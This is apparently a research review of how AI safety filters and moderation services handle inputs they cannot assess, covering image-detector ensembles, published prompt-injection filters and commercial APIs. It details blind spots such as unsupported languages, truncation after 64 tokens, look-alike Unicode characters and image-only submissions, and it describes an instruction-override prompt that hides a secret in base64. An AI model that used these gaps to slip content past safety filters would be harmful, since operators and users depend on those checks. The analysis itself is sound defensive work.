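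Let *a* be the accuracy and *m* the mean output. If most outputs are close to 0 or 1, *m* is roughly the share of images that the combiner labelled "AI". Since half the images really were AI-generated, recall is then about *a* + *m* − 0.5, and the false-positive rate is about *m* − *a* + 0.5. With half the scores missing, this gives:

| Treatment of a missing score | Accuracy | Mean output | Estimated recall | Estimated false-positive rate |
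|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with 0 | 69.65% | 0.2056 | 40% | 1% |
| Leave marked as missing | 73.30% | 0.7557 | 99% | 52% |
| Replace with the detector's average | 83.70% | 0.5551 | 89% | 22% |

The two treatments have similar accuracy but make opposite kinds of errors. With zeros, the combiner misses about six fakes in ten and raises almost no false alarms, as in the worked example with Thai inputs, whereas with marked gaps it catches nearly every fake but flags about half of the real photographs. These estimates are rough, but the contrast doesn't depend on the assumption about outputs near 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the published figures imply a recall between 39% and 61% with zeros and at least 74% with marked gaps.

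After a reviewer's question, the team found another weakness in the absolute numbers. In the samples they checked, all the real photographs shared one JPEG compression setting and all the generated faces shared another, so software could separate the two groups from the file header alone. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) documents a similar bias in GenImage, a large collection used to train such detectors, where the real images are compressed and the generated ones are not. Compressing the generated images sharply reduced a trained detector's recall, while its precision stayed near one. Some of the accuracy on the faces may therefore come from compression rather than from traces of AI generation.

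This flaw affects comparisons between treatments less, because every treatment used the same images and scores. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) corrected the bias in GenImage and found that the ranking of detectors stayed the same, while the apparent effect of compression changed. The ranking of zeros, gaps and averages will likely hold too, though the size of the differences between them may change.

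### Files that made the detectors fail

None of the detectors failed on any of the 2,000 faces or on a second set of 80 images, so the team assembled 14 inputs to provoke failures, all of kinds that a deployed system can receive.

The system handled most of these inputs well. All five scores were available for unusual colour formats, an animated GIF, a truncated file and a 6,000 × 6,000 image. The system correctly raised an error for each of the three unreadable inputs: an empty file, a text document renamed as a picture and a file with a corrupted checksum.

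The remaining two inputs, a single-pixel image and a strip measuring 4,096 by 3 pixels, made only some of the detectors fail. For the single pixel, only Nonescape returned a score, 0.019 (a confident "real"), but the system's output was 0.9985 (a near-certain "AI"). For the strip, Nonescape and VQGAN/Swin returned 0.2824 and 0.2245, both on the "real" side, but the output was 0.9991.

The "degraded" flag appeared both times, so an operator who checked it would have been warned, but a program that used only the probability would have missed it. The system's ordinary mistakes were much less confident. Of the 106 faces that the deployed combiner misclassified, only seven had an output above 0.9 or below 0.1. Sending borderline outputs to a reviewer would have caught many of those mistakes but neither of these two.

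### Why marking the gaps was not enough

The cause is how XGBoost handles a missing value. Each branching point in a tree compares one score with a cut-off and sends the image left or right. A missing score can't be compared with anything, so every branching point has a default direction. During training, XGBoost tries sending all the examples with a missing score to the right, then to the left, and keeps whichever direction improves the predictions more (Chen and Guestrin, *XGBoost*, 2016).

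If no training example has a missing score, both directions do equally well. The program still has to store one, and its choice then rests on how it breaks ties and not on any evidence. In the Singh team's combiner, these arbitrary defaults pointed almost unanimously towards "AI", and the trees' outputs added up. The team confirmed this by giving the combiner inputs made up entirely of one substitute:

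| All five scores | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006 |
| Each detector's average | 0.5990 |
| Missing | 0.9995 |

Half of the test images were AI-generated, so a combiner with no information should return about 0.5, or log-odds of 0. It returned log-odds of −7.4 when the missing scores were recorded as zeros and +7.6 when they were marked as missing. Replacing the zeros with missing-value markers therefore turned a confident "real" into an almost equally confident "AI". In a safety filter, an error in that direction would at least block content instead of letting it through, but the direction was an accident of this particular model.

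Other software has its own conventions for missing values. According to XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the program's linear version treats them as zeros, so choosing that version brings back silent abstention even if the programmer has marked every failure correctly. CatBoost, a similar program, by default treats a missing value as lower than any real one, which on a harm scale would mean "safest". If a score was never missing in training but is missing later, scikit-learn's *HistGradientBoostingClassifier* sends the input to the branch that received the most training examples.

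In a GitHub discussion titled *BUG(?) Missing-values in RandomForest only during inference time*, a scikit-learn contributor questioned the same convention for another of the library's models. The contributor argued that with 1,000 training examples of one class and 10 of the other, a missing value pushes the prediction towards the larger class when it should carry no information. In a safety filter trained on ordinary traffic, the larger class is harmless content. The contributor proposed choosing the branch at random, in proportion to the number of examples on each side. Another participant replied that no strategy was right or wrong in general, and the developers disagreed about whether to warn users.

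### Failures that come together

All three AIDE scores were missing in both bad cases. *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), which introduced AIDE, describes the step responsible. The detector cuts an image into squares 32 pixels wide, measures how much fine detail each one contains, and analyses the squares with the most and the least. An image three pixels across is too small to contain one of these squares. Every version of AIDE uses this step, so when it fails on a file, the ensemble loses three of its five scores at once.

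Random deletion almost never removes all three AIDE scores at once. If each score goes missing independently 10% of the time, all three are missing for 0.1% of images, or about two of the 2,000 faces. If a step they share fails on 10% of images, all three are missing for 200 faces. The first experiment therefore understates the damage from the kind of failure that occurred, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

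Separately built components can fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch program, and their programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran 48 programs on a million inputs and found 429 on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. The same few bugs turned up across different models and programming languages, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous.

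Redundancy still helped, since the average program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote among three failed on 131 on average. Those failures were wrong answers, not abstentions, but three versions of one detector similarly provide much less protection than three different detectors. Removing two of the AIDE versions had no measurable effect on the retrained combiner's AUC on the faces.

### The quorum rule and the average of the survivors

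The team then tried two fixed rules that operate outside the combiner and need no training. Their quorum rule required scores from at least two different designs, with the three AIDE versions counting as one. If the quorum was met but some scores were missing, the system bypassed the combiner and averaged the scores it had, which amounts to renormalisation with equal weights.

| | Single pixel | 4,096 × 3 strip |
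|---|---|---|
| Scores missing | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Scores received | 0.019 | 0.2824 and 0.2245 |
| Output of the deployed combiner | 0.9985 | 0.9991 |
| Designs reporting | 1 | 2 |
| Output under the new rules | No verdict | 0.2535 |

Singh and colleagues credit the quorum rule with preventing both failures, but it prevented only one. Averaging prevented the other, which involved the strip. The strip had two designs reporting and met the quorum, so the output would have remained 0.9991 if the combiner had still produced the verdict.

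With all five scores available, a plain average classified 87.10% of the faces correctly, compared with 94.70% for the deployed combiner. The average for the strip also relies partly on VQGAN/Swin, which had an AUC of only 0.62 on the faces. The new output is an improvement because it agrees with the detectors that worked, but two constructed files can't show how often such an output would be correct.

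The team first recommended training the combiner on missing data, but later withdrew this as their main advice because training can cover only failures that someone has observed or thought of. They had observed none and invented 14, and a fifteenth kind of failure might again produce an arbitrary answer. A quorum rule behaves predictably whatever caused the gap. The refitting results are a reason to use both methods, since a combiner trained on expected gaps kept about 90% accuracy where a quorum rule would sometimes have given no answer.

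However, a quorum rule counts any component that returns a number, so an English-only classifier that scores a Thai prompt at 0.03 helps to meet the quorum. The rule protects against silent abstention only if something else first flags such scores as abstentions.

### Unfamiliar images that every detector scored

The experiment began with faults, such as files that a detector couldn't process. How often these faults happen in service is unknown. Zero failures in 2,080 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%, or up to 14,000 failures a day on a service handling ten million images daily. But the 2,080 images weren't a sample of any service's traffic, and an attacker who knew about the fault could send any number of one-pixel images.

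The same mistake appears in other teams' code. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined online data services that AI agents use as tools, and found that some returned zero results for an unrecognised search term, just as they would for a valid search with no matches. In 94 test runs that ended with an empty result, the agent tried another term only 11 times and never recovered the missing data. In 41% of cases the user received a false negative, such as a statement that no matching records existed.

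The Singh study's closest parallel to unfamiliar language is its second image set, which has 80 screenshots, 30 of them AI-generated. The screenshots differed from the faces in subject, source and file format. Every detector returned a score for every screenshot, so the abstention contract never applied and a quorum rule would have been met each time. But the scores were close to worthless. The deployed combiner was right on half of the screenshots, while answering "real" every time would have been right on 62.5%. VQGAN/Swin did answer "real" every time, so it missed all 30 AI-generated screenshots.

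With only 80 images, the team could not show that any detector did better or worse than guessing. They also couldn't tell whether the subject matter or the compression was to blame, because taking a screenshot removes the compression differences that may have helped the detectors on the faces. They suggest separating the two explanations by compressing both groups of faces identically and scoring them again, which would take little work, but they hadn't done it. No component reported a problem, and the "degraded" flag stayed off for all 80 images.

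## How published hybrid guards treat a layer that finds nothing

Singh and colleagues could mark a failed detector's score as missing because they had added a value that means "missing". Only one of six published text filter designs documents such a value, and only for one of its three layers. Most of these filters target prompt injection, in which an attacker's text gets a language model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's.

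*Sentra-Guard*, the multilingual filter that uses a weighted sum of three scores, translates each prompt into English before scoring it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compares hand-written rules, word-frequency models, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and fine-tuned classifiers, alone and in combination. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own filter, CASCADE, in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. CASCADE screens text that language models exchange with outside tools through that protocol, a common standard. *detecting-ai-model-prompt-injection-attacks skill*, by the developer mukul975, documents an open-source detector with published weights.

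The other two designs are mainly useful for contrast. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for chatbots that look up documents before answering. Its three layers check the user's message, the assembled prompt and the answer, respectively. *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (Sharma, Tapas and Patra, 2026) uses five detectors, most with thresholds that vary by subject and user.

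| Design | Languages | Combining rule | Result when a layer finds nothing | Output for "cannot assess" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sentra-Guard* | Over 100, through translation into English | Weighted sum, with human review near the threshold or on disagreement | Low probability or similarity | None |
| Akinrele and Gowda | English, with German forms for two families of rules | Several, including a fallback in an uncertain band | No points from the rules | None |
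| Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş | English embedding model, mostly English test texts | Fused score with bands for allow, review and block | Injection mode "none" and a low score | None |
| mukul975 | English phrases in the documented patterns | Weighted sum | 0 from the pattern layer | "SKIPPED" or "ERROR", for the classifier only |
| Ahmed and colleagues | English phrases in the documented patterns | Layers in sequence, with blocking at the first and last | The text passes without a flag | None |
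| Sharma and colleagues | Not stated | Refusal if any detector crosses its threshold | Depends on the direction of the scale | None |

### Translation before screening

*Sentra-Guard* translates non-English input into English before any scoring layer runs. If the translations are good, no layer has to score a language it wasn't built for.

The difficulty moves to the translator, which the paper treats as a trusted component. In the published algorithm, the translator passes on its English text without any measure of the translation's reliability. If the translation loses the harmful meaning, all three layers receive the same harmless-looking English and give it low scores. Those scores agree with each other and lie far from the threshold, so neither condition for human review applies. The paper acknowledges that translation may lose an attack's intent in low-resource languages and heavily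 mixed-language text.

The tests covered five widely spoken languages and four protected models, though not every combination. The table gives the share of attacks detected.

| Protected model | English | French | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 98.7% | – | 97.5% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.5% | 98.1% | – | – | – |
| Gemini Flash | – | – | 98.2% | – | 96.8% |
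| Mistral 7B | 96.5% | – | 96.2% | 94.3% | – |

With the same protected model, detection in Arabic was 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points lower than in English. Detection in English alone varied by 3 points between models, so language wasn't the largest source of variation. The results are encouraging for major languages, but they give little evidence about languages that translation programs handle badly. The paper calls the translation layer critical to the results but reports no run without it.

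Its error analysis includes one case of layers failing together. The filter missed one of 24,145 adversarial prompts. In that prompt, look-alike Unicode characters replaced ordinary letters, which lowered both the similarity to known attacks and the classifier's confidence, so the total score fell below the threshold. The layers had no way to flag the strange characters.

The reported rate of one miss in 24,145 is hard to trust. The main dataset has 28,000 prompts, judging by its name, so a 15% test split would contain about 4,200. Most of the 24,145 must have come from elsewhere, possibly from the training data. The paper also describes a second dataset as both part of the classifier's training data and reserved for evaluation.

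The software also cuts long prompts to the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 50 English words. The paper mentions no second pass over the rest, so an attack that follows a harmless opening paragraph may never reach the classifier.

### Rules that award no points

Akinrele and Gowda's rules cover two languages unevenly. Each match adds a fixed number of points, such as 3.6 for an attempt to override earlier instructions and 2.8 for an attempt to evade detection. A prompt that does both gets another 2.0. A prompt that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and send a secret word in base64, a way of encoding data as plain characters, therefore scores 8.4. It also triggers a separate high-risk alert.

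The documented German patterns cover only overriding instructions and assigning the model a new role. A German version of this prompt could get the 3.6 points for the override, but if the evasion patterns didn't match the German wording, it would not get the other 4.8 points or trigger the alert. A French version could score zero. Unless the code stops the total at zero, a long French prompt might score below zero, because the rules subtract 0.4 points from prompts above 220 tokens and 0.6 from those above 320.

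The software saves the names of the rules that matched, so an operator can see why a prompt got a high score. For the French attack, that list could be empty, just as it would be for a request for a recipe.

A layer that finds nothing can still return a nonzero score. The study's word-frequency model has a vocabulary of at most 20,000 words and word pairs. If a prompt contains none of them, the model returns a constant learned in training. Of the 694 training prompts, 504 were adversarial, so this constant may lean towards "harmful". A similar model trained on ordinary traffic would probably lean towards "safe". The paper doesn't report the constant, but it could determine how the filter treats every prompt in a language absent from the model's training data.

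### An open-source detector with published weights

The detector that mukul975 documents weights patterns at 0.3, heuristics at 0.2 and a classifier at 0.5. The pattern layer adds 0.25 to its score for each match, up to 1. The heuristic layer measures seven features of the text, such as the share of capital letters and the density of instruction words. If two layers return zero, the combined score can't exceed the weight of the third.

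| Layer that finds something | Highest combined score |
|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.50 |
| Patterns, with four or more matches | 0.30 |
| Heuristics | 0.20 |
| Patterns, with one match | 0.075 |

The practical effect of these limits depends on the score at which the detector blocks a prompt, which the documentation doesn't give. The documented threshold of 0.85 applies to the classifier's own probability. If the code also applied that threshold to the combined score, the detector wouldn't block a prompt with a fully confident classifier result and four pattern matches, because the total would be only 0.80. If the code instead blocks whenever the classifier's probability passes 0.85, zeros from the other layers can't prevent a block.

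Detecting an attack in an unfamiliar language would depend heavily on the classifier, because the example phrases for the patterns are all in English and the heuristic feature with the largest weight counts instruction words. The overview mentions "language mixing" as a heuristic, but none of the seven features in the detailed list measures it.

The documentation reports 99.1% accuracy for the classifier on a held-out test set. Akinrele and Gowda tested the same classifier on three collections of unfamiliar prompts. At a false-positive rate of 5%, its recall was 21%, 0.3% and 33%, so the layer with half the weight can contribute very little on some kinds of input. They chose the collections by kind of prompt, not by language, so the figures don't measure how the classifier handles foreign text.

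This is also the only design with a form of explicit abstention. Besides "INJECTION" and "SAFE", the classifier's label can be "SKIPPED" or "ERROR". But the result also includes a classifier score between 0 and 1, and the documentation doesn't specify which number accompanies "SKIPPED". It describes the combined score as coming from "all active layers", which might mean that the code renormalises the weights. If the code instead records 0 and keeps the weights unchanged, the combined score doesn't show that the classifier abstained.

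### Reversing the scale

A score of zero can mean "unsafe". The system that Sharma and colleagues describe refuses a request if its safety score falls below a threshold of 0.95 for medical questions or 0.70 for creative writing. If a detector crashed and returned zero, the system would refuse requests, and the operator would soon hear about it from users.

Reversing the scale helps less with a keyword list that finds nothing. If the scale measures safety, text without banned words would naturally score 1, so an attack in a language the list doesn't cover would still pass. The published formulas are also inconsistent about the scale's direction. The confidence score rises with the model's uncertainty, yet the system refuses when that score is low.

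In its strict mode, the system caught every unsafe prompt, but only half of its refusals were correct. A filter that refused everything would get the same result on a test set in which half the prompts were unsafe. The paper doesn't give the proportion of unsafe prompts in its test set, so it's unclear how much the detectors contributed.

### What reaches the review band

Scores usually determine which inputs go to review, even though review seems a natural place for inputs that a layer can't assess. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş describe a filter, CASCADE, that sends a text to a human reviewer if its combined score is from 0.36 up to 0.49 and blocks it if the score is higher. Some conflicts between the rules and the embedding layer also lead to review. If both layers find nothing, there is no conflict and the filter allows the text.

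The embedding layer compares each text with 565 reference texts. The audit doesn't describe a cutoff distance beyond which the layer produces no score. The filter seems to catch familiar texts more often. Among malicious texts without added framing, it caught 92% of those in the reference set and 83% of the others. The audit reports this as an association because the two groups may differ in other ways.

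Akinrele and Gowda tested a similar arrangement, in which an English embedding model sorts prompts into benign, harmful and uncertain, and only the uncertain ones go to a fallback. Like GuardChain, this design is therefore weak against confident errors. One version, whose fallback included the rules, also performed worse than the embedding model alone on all three unfamiliar collections. With the false-positive rate held at 5%, recall fell from 41% to 19%, from 10% to 7% and from 24% to 9%. One possible reason is that the two models' scores weren't on a common scale, so mixing them disturbed the ranking of prompts.

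CASCADE's published records let readers count the outcomes for texts in which its rule layer found nothing. The test used 5,000 texts, 3,479 of them malicious. This table counts both review and blocking as catches.

| Result from the rule layer | Malicious texts | Caught by the whole filter | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,906 | 2,829 (97%) | 77 |
| Not flagged | 573 | 468 (82%) | 105 |

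The other layers made up for most of the rule layer's misses. The 15-point gap overstates the recall lost to a silent layer, because the test texts differ in how easy they are to detect. About two thirds of them consist of another text inside one of five fixed wrappers, such as an imitation of a tool's output. The four malicious wrappers contain attack phrases, which make the texts easier to detect. About 90% of the malicious texts that the rule layer didn't flag had no wrapper. The filter caught 86% of all malicious texts without a wrapper, so 82% is only slightly below its usual rate for such texts.

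The catches also depended on human reviewers, because the filter blocked only four of the 468 texts and sent the other 464 to review. Without a judge, CASCADE sent 68.5% of all texts to review and blocked about 1%. If the queued texts went through unreviewed, recall would drop from 94.8% to 0.8%.

Adding a local Llama 3 model as a judge didn't raise recall. The judge received 1,628 texts from the review band and moved 1,492 of them to "block", which cut the share of texts left for reviewers to 38.6%. But as the arithmetic of a cascade predicts, it couldn't catch the 182 malicious texts that the filter had already allowed, because none of them reached it.

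MCP-Guard, a similar system that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş discuss, replaces the English embedding model with a multilingual one, which should make fewer languages unfamiliar to it. But it calls its judge only when a score falls in a narrow band, and its developers state that over 90% of traffic bypasses the judge.

### When the description doesn't match the software

Published descriptions are imperfect evidence of how a filter behaves. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared their description of CASCADE with its records, they found that the 93 patterns they had described and tested separately were not the rule layer running inside the filter. They also found that the blocking threshold produced no blocks after the 48th request. The filter blocked twelve malicious texts early in the run but sent them to review when they came up again.

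They also found that CASCADE's output guard, which should check a system's responses for leaked passwords and keys, was running on the wrong kind of input. The test corpus contained no responses, so the software gave the guard the first 100 characters of each input instead. The guard blocked 27 texts, 23 of them harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. A layer given the wrong kind of input can therefore produce false alarms as well as misses, and neither result shows that the input was unsuitable.

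Such discrepancies may exist in the other five designs too. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could find theirs because they had kept each layer's result for every text. But they hadn't saved the combined scores or the thresholds in force for each request, so they couldn't fully reconstruct the decisions.

### Removing a layer is not the same as silencing it

Researchers often measure a layer's contribution with an ablation, removing the layer and running the system again. Ahmed and colleagues tested every combination of their three layers.

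| Layers running | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All three | 11.3% |
| Without the message layer | 22.4% |
| Without the prompt layer | 26.7% |
| Without the answer layer | 31.5% |
| Answer layer alone | 38.6% |
| None | 71.4% |

Their filter has no weighted sum, so a layer that finds nothing has nearly the same effect as a missing one. The table therefore gives a rough idea of how many more attacks succeed when a layer finds nothing. Removing one layer doubles or nearly triples the number of successful attacks. If an attack's language got past both the message and the prompt layers, the success rate might approach 38.6%. It could be even higher, since the answer layer also relies partly on fixed phrases.

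The false-positive rates are a reason for some caution about these figures. With all three layers running, the filter stopped or altered 4.8% of harmless messages, compared with 5.1% for the message layer alone. Later layers can't undo a block by the first one, so the rate shouldn't have fallen if the thresholds were unchanged. The paper attributes the drop to the prompt layer removing injections before they reach the answer layer, but harmless messages contain no injections.

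In a weighted or trained combination, removing a layer and silencing it can have very different effects. Akinrele and Gowda combined a classifier called RoBERTa with their rules by training a small model on both outputs. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, adding the rules raised recall from 11% to 28% on one unfamiliar collection, but only from 44% to 46% and from 10% to 12% on the other two. These figures compare RoBERTa alone with a combination trained to use the rules, so they don't show what happens if the rules return nothing while the combination keeps its trained weights. The difference matters because refitting the combiner in the image-detection experiment removed most of the damage from missing scores.

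The remaining tests are less relevant to the question. *Sentra-Guard* reports 86.2% recall for its entailment model alone but no result with one of the three scoring layers removed. CASCADE's test of rules alone used a different rule layer from the one in the full filter, so comparing the two results can't isolate the effect of any one component.

None of these six works measures how many more attacks get through when a text filter's weights stay fixed and one layer returns zero on a language it doesn't cover. The CASCADE corpus includes more than a hundred texts in which Turkish tool descriptions contain hidden instructions, but the audit doesn't report results for them separately.

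## What the documentation of commercial moderation services shows

Companies that sell moderation as a cloud service publish the exact format of their results because customers have to write programs that read them. So anyone can check whether a service has a way to report that it couldn't assess an input. The documents don't give figures on how often services fail to assess an input or how much harmful content gets through as a result. The CASCADE audit also found that software doesn't always match its description.

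The table compares four services. "Languages tested" refers to each company's main text filters.

| Service | Languages tested | Result when nothing is found | Ways to report an input that wasn't assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 84 entries | Action "NONE" | Request errors only |
| OpenAI moderation | 40 in a 2024 test | "flagged" is false | A list of input types for each score, and an error result |
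| Google Model Armor | 9 | "NO_MATCH_FOUND" | "Skipped", "partial" and "failure" statuses |
| Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | 8 | Severity 0 | No value on the severity scale |

None of the four has a documented signal for an unsupported language.

### Amazon's lists of supported languages

A guardrail in Amazon's service is a set of filters that the customer configures. Amazon's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists content filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. Customers can also define topics to deny, list banned words, screen for personal data, and check whether an answer is grounded in a source text.

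Customers choose between two tiers for content filters and denied topics. The Classic tier covers English, French and Spanish. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced the Standard tier with support for up to 60 languages, and the list has since grown. The next table counts the entries in AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Some languages have two entries because AWS lists their scripts separately. "Tuned" means that AWS has tuned and tested the underlying models for a language; for the remaining entries, it has only tested them.

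| Filter | Tier | Entries | Tuned | Thai | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters and prompt attacks | Standard | 84 | 17 | Yes | No |
| Content filters and prompt attacks | Classic | 3 | 3 | No | No |
| Denied topics | Standard | 100 | 17 | Yes | Yes |
| Denied topics | Classic | 3 | 3 | No | No |
| Word filters | Single list | 3 | 0 | No | No |
| Sensitive information | Single list | 17 | 17 | No | No |
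| Grounding checks | Single list | 3 | 3 | No | No |

The last row may be out of date, because AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes a Standard tier for grounding checks too. It lists "extensive language support" for that tier but doesn't name the languages.

Sixteen entries appear under denied topics but not under content filters. Twelve are languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Lao, Mongolian, Scottish Gaelic, Shona, Sindhi, Somali, Tigrinya, Xhosa and Zulu. The other four are Chinese, Greek, Hindi and Japanese written in Latin letters. Hindi in its own script is one of the 17 languages for which AWS has tuned its content filters, so support for a Hindi message can depend on the script its author used.

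Only the denied-topics filter, then, has documented support for Amharic. It can catch a threat or a slur only if the customer has defined a topic that covers it. A customer who tested the guardrail with a denied topic in Amharic might see it work and wrongly conclude that the hate filter works in Amharic too.

AWS warns that "Guardrails are ineffective with languages that aren't supported" and strongly recommends testing the languages a customer intends to use. It doesn't publish recall by language, so "ineffective" could mean that the filters catch nothing or too little to be useful.

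### What Amazon's interface returns

A customer's program can send text to a guardrail through the ApplyGuardrail interface. AWS's reference page, *ApplyGuardrail*, lists seven errors specific to this call. Six concern permissions, missing resources, quotas, excessive traffic, server failures and unavailability. The seventh is a general validation error for input that breaks the service's constraints. It could cover an unsupported language, but AWS doesn't mention language there. The service therefore most likely accepts the Amharic message and returns a normal reply.

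When an AWS guardrail detects nothing, its reply contains the action "NONE", an empty list of outputs and an empty assessment. *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (AWS, 2026) shows this reply for a harmless question about reliable car brands. The customer's program would receive the same reply if the hate filter missed an Amharic slur.

Customers can request a fuller reply that includes filters that detected nothing, but this is of limited help. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* specifies that, for each category of harm, the service classifies every statement at one of four confidence levels: NONE, LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* makes the confidence field compulsory. The filter therefore has to assign a level to text it can't read, and the lowest level, NONE, is also the level for harmless text. The fuller reply leaves out word filters that found nothing,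 so customers can't use it to confirm that the word list ran.

Two other fields also don't show whether a filter supports the language of the text. One counts the units of text each filter processed, which shows that the filter ran. The other reports coverage, which AWS defines in *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* as the number of characters the guardrail guarded, out of the total. A 200-character Amharic message could therefore have full coverage from a filter that doesn't support Amharic.

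Customers can work around this by detecting the language themselves and checking it against AWS's lists before relying on the result. This adds explicit abstention from outside the service, but it is only as reliable as the language detector.

### OpenAI's zeros for images

OpenAI's moderation guide documents a case of silent abstention. The company's moderation model gives a score from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm, but seven of these accept only text. If a program sends an image without text, the model returns 0 in all seven. The text-only categories are hate, harassment, illicit advice, a more serious version of each of these three, and sexual content involving minors. The six that accept both text and images are violence, graphic violence, sexual content and three kinds of self-harm content.

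Suppose a user uploads a screenshot of a racist rant, and the application sends only the image. The hate score is 0, and a program that reads only the score will treat the image as free of hate.

A program can avoid this mistake by checking the category_applied_input_types field in OpenAI's reply, which lists the kinds of input each category's score applies to. If the list for hate doesn't include "image", the program should treat the zero as a missing score.

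The field also helps when a post combines an image with a caption. If the caption is "look at this", the hate score will probably be low, but it applies only to the caption. A program that checks only whether the list is empty would accept that score for the whole post. The program needs to check that the list includes every kind of input in the request.

OpenAI also separates failures from scores. When developers request moderation together with a generated answer, the reply contains one moderation result for the input and one for the output. If a moderation step can't finish, its result has the type "error" and contains a message instead of scores. The main model still generates its answer, so the application has to decide whether to show it.

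The guide's Python, JavaScript and Java examples check for an error before they read the "flagged" field. If code skipped that check and the field was missing, Python would normally stop the program, but JavaScript would return "undefined", which an ordinary if-statement treats as false. In JavaScript, a failed moderation request would therefore look the same as one that flagged nothing.

Neither mechanism covers human languages. The guide doesn't list supported languages, and the documented result has no field for language. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), which introduced the current model, reports that it did better than its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages tested. The largest gain was 6.4-fold, in Telugu. OpenAI's chart measures how well each model separates unsafe examples from safe ones, on a scale with a maximum of 1. If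 the gain refers to that measure, the earlier model can't have scored above 0.16 in Telugu, and developers who used it would have received unreliable scores with nothing to mark them as unreliable.

### When Google's service skips an input

Google's Model Armor has the most detailed status information of the four. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* defines three kinds. The match state records whether a filter found something. The execution state records whether an individual filter ran or the service skipped it, and an optional message can give the reason. The invocation result summarises the whole request as SUCCESS, PARTIAL or FAILURE. By these definitions, "no match" can mean three different things:

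| Overall match state | Invocation result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NO_MATCH_FOUND | SUCCESS | Every filter ran and found nothing |
| NO_MATCH_FOUND | PARTIAL | At least one filter did not run, and the others found nothing |
| NO_MATCH_FOUND | FAILURE | No filter ran |

Google's own explanation of NO_MATCH_FOUND is that the "input passed all filters", which is accurate only for the first row.

The reference gives server errors and permission problems as possible causes of a skip. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* and Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* add several more inputs that the service can't fully assess:

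| Input | Documented result |
|---|---|
| Text above a filter's token limit, with nothing found | Skipped |
| Text or file larger than 4 MB | Skipped |
| Image sent to a region without image screening | FAILURE |
| Text whose declared and detected languages differ | Skipped, until February 27, 2026 |
| Text encoded in Base64 or hexadecimal | None given |
| Links after the first 256 | None given |
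| Text in an untested language | None given |

The rule for long text is a good example of explicit abstention. When text exceeds the limit, most filters still report a match if they find harmful content. If they find none, they report a skip, because the unread part might be harmful. The filter for sensitive data reports a skip in either case. The same reasoning would apply to text with more than 256 links, since an attacker could put the malicious link last, but Google documents no status for that.

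The language of a text led to a "skipped" status in only one documented case, which a change to Model Armor removed in February 2026. Developers can turn on multi-language detection and optionally declare the language of a request. Before the change, Model Armor compared the declared language with the one it detected, and skipped the request if they differed. It now relies on the declared language and doesn't run its own detection. For example, if a program declares every message to be English, Model Armor would previously have skipped a Thai message, but now evaluates it as English. The change probably prevented many skips caused by the detector misidentifying a language.

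Even that status signalled a disagreement about the language, so a correctly declared Thai message would not have triggered it. Google has tested its safety and prompt-injection filters in English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, German, Mandarin, Japanese and Korean. The filters can work in other languages, but the quality may vary. Nothing in the reference links skips to untested languages, so a harmful Thai message that the filters miss presumably comes back with NO_MATCH_FOUND and SUCCESS.

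Developers have to enable multi-language detection, either in each request, as Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* describes, or through another setting. Its availability also depends on the region when Google enforces rules on where it processes data, according to Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region*. A March 2026 release note mentions a translation process for non-English requests. If the filters score the translated text, they depend on the translator, as *Sentra-Guard* does, and no documented status indicates a poor translation.

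### Microsoft's languages and Perspective's error

Microsoft has specifically trained and tested its Content Safety models in Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. In answers to customers' questions, Microsoft says that the service can work in other languages, but that the quality might vary and customers should do their own testing. Microsoft advertises support for more than 100 languages in the service's catalogue entry, *Azure AI Content Safety*.

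Amharic is "supported" at Microsoft and "unsupported" in Amazon's content filters, but this doesn't show that Microsoft's filters handle it better. Microsoft's label means little, since a copy of its language page marks 107 entries as supported, including "Unknown language". Amazon calls a language supported only if it has at least tested its models in that language.

According to the language page, the service also detects the language of a text automatically, so it should often be able to identify text outside the eight trained languages. But Microsoft describes the service's results in a blog post as severity ratings from 0 to 7, and all eight numbers are levels of severity, so none of them is free to mark a text as being in an untrained language.

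Some features cover fewer languages. Detection of copyrighted material, checks on whether an answer is grounded in its sources, and standard custom categories work only in English. According to Microsoft's answers to customers, however, custom categories "work well in English only" but accept training examples in other languages. An operator would naturally use custom categories to catch, say, local slang for a drug. Amazon's word filters could serve the same purpose, but they support only three languages. So apart from Amazon's denied topics, operators have fewer tools for filling a gap in an unusual language.

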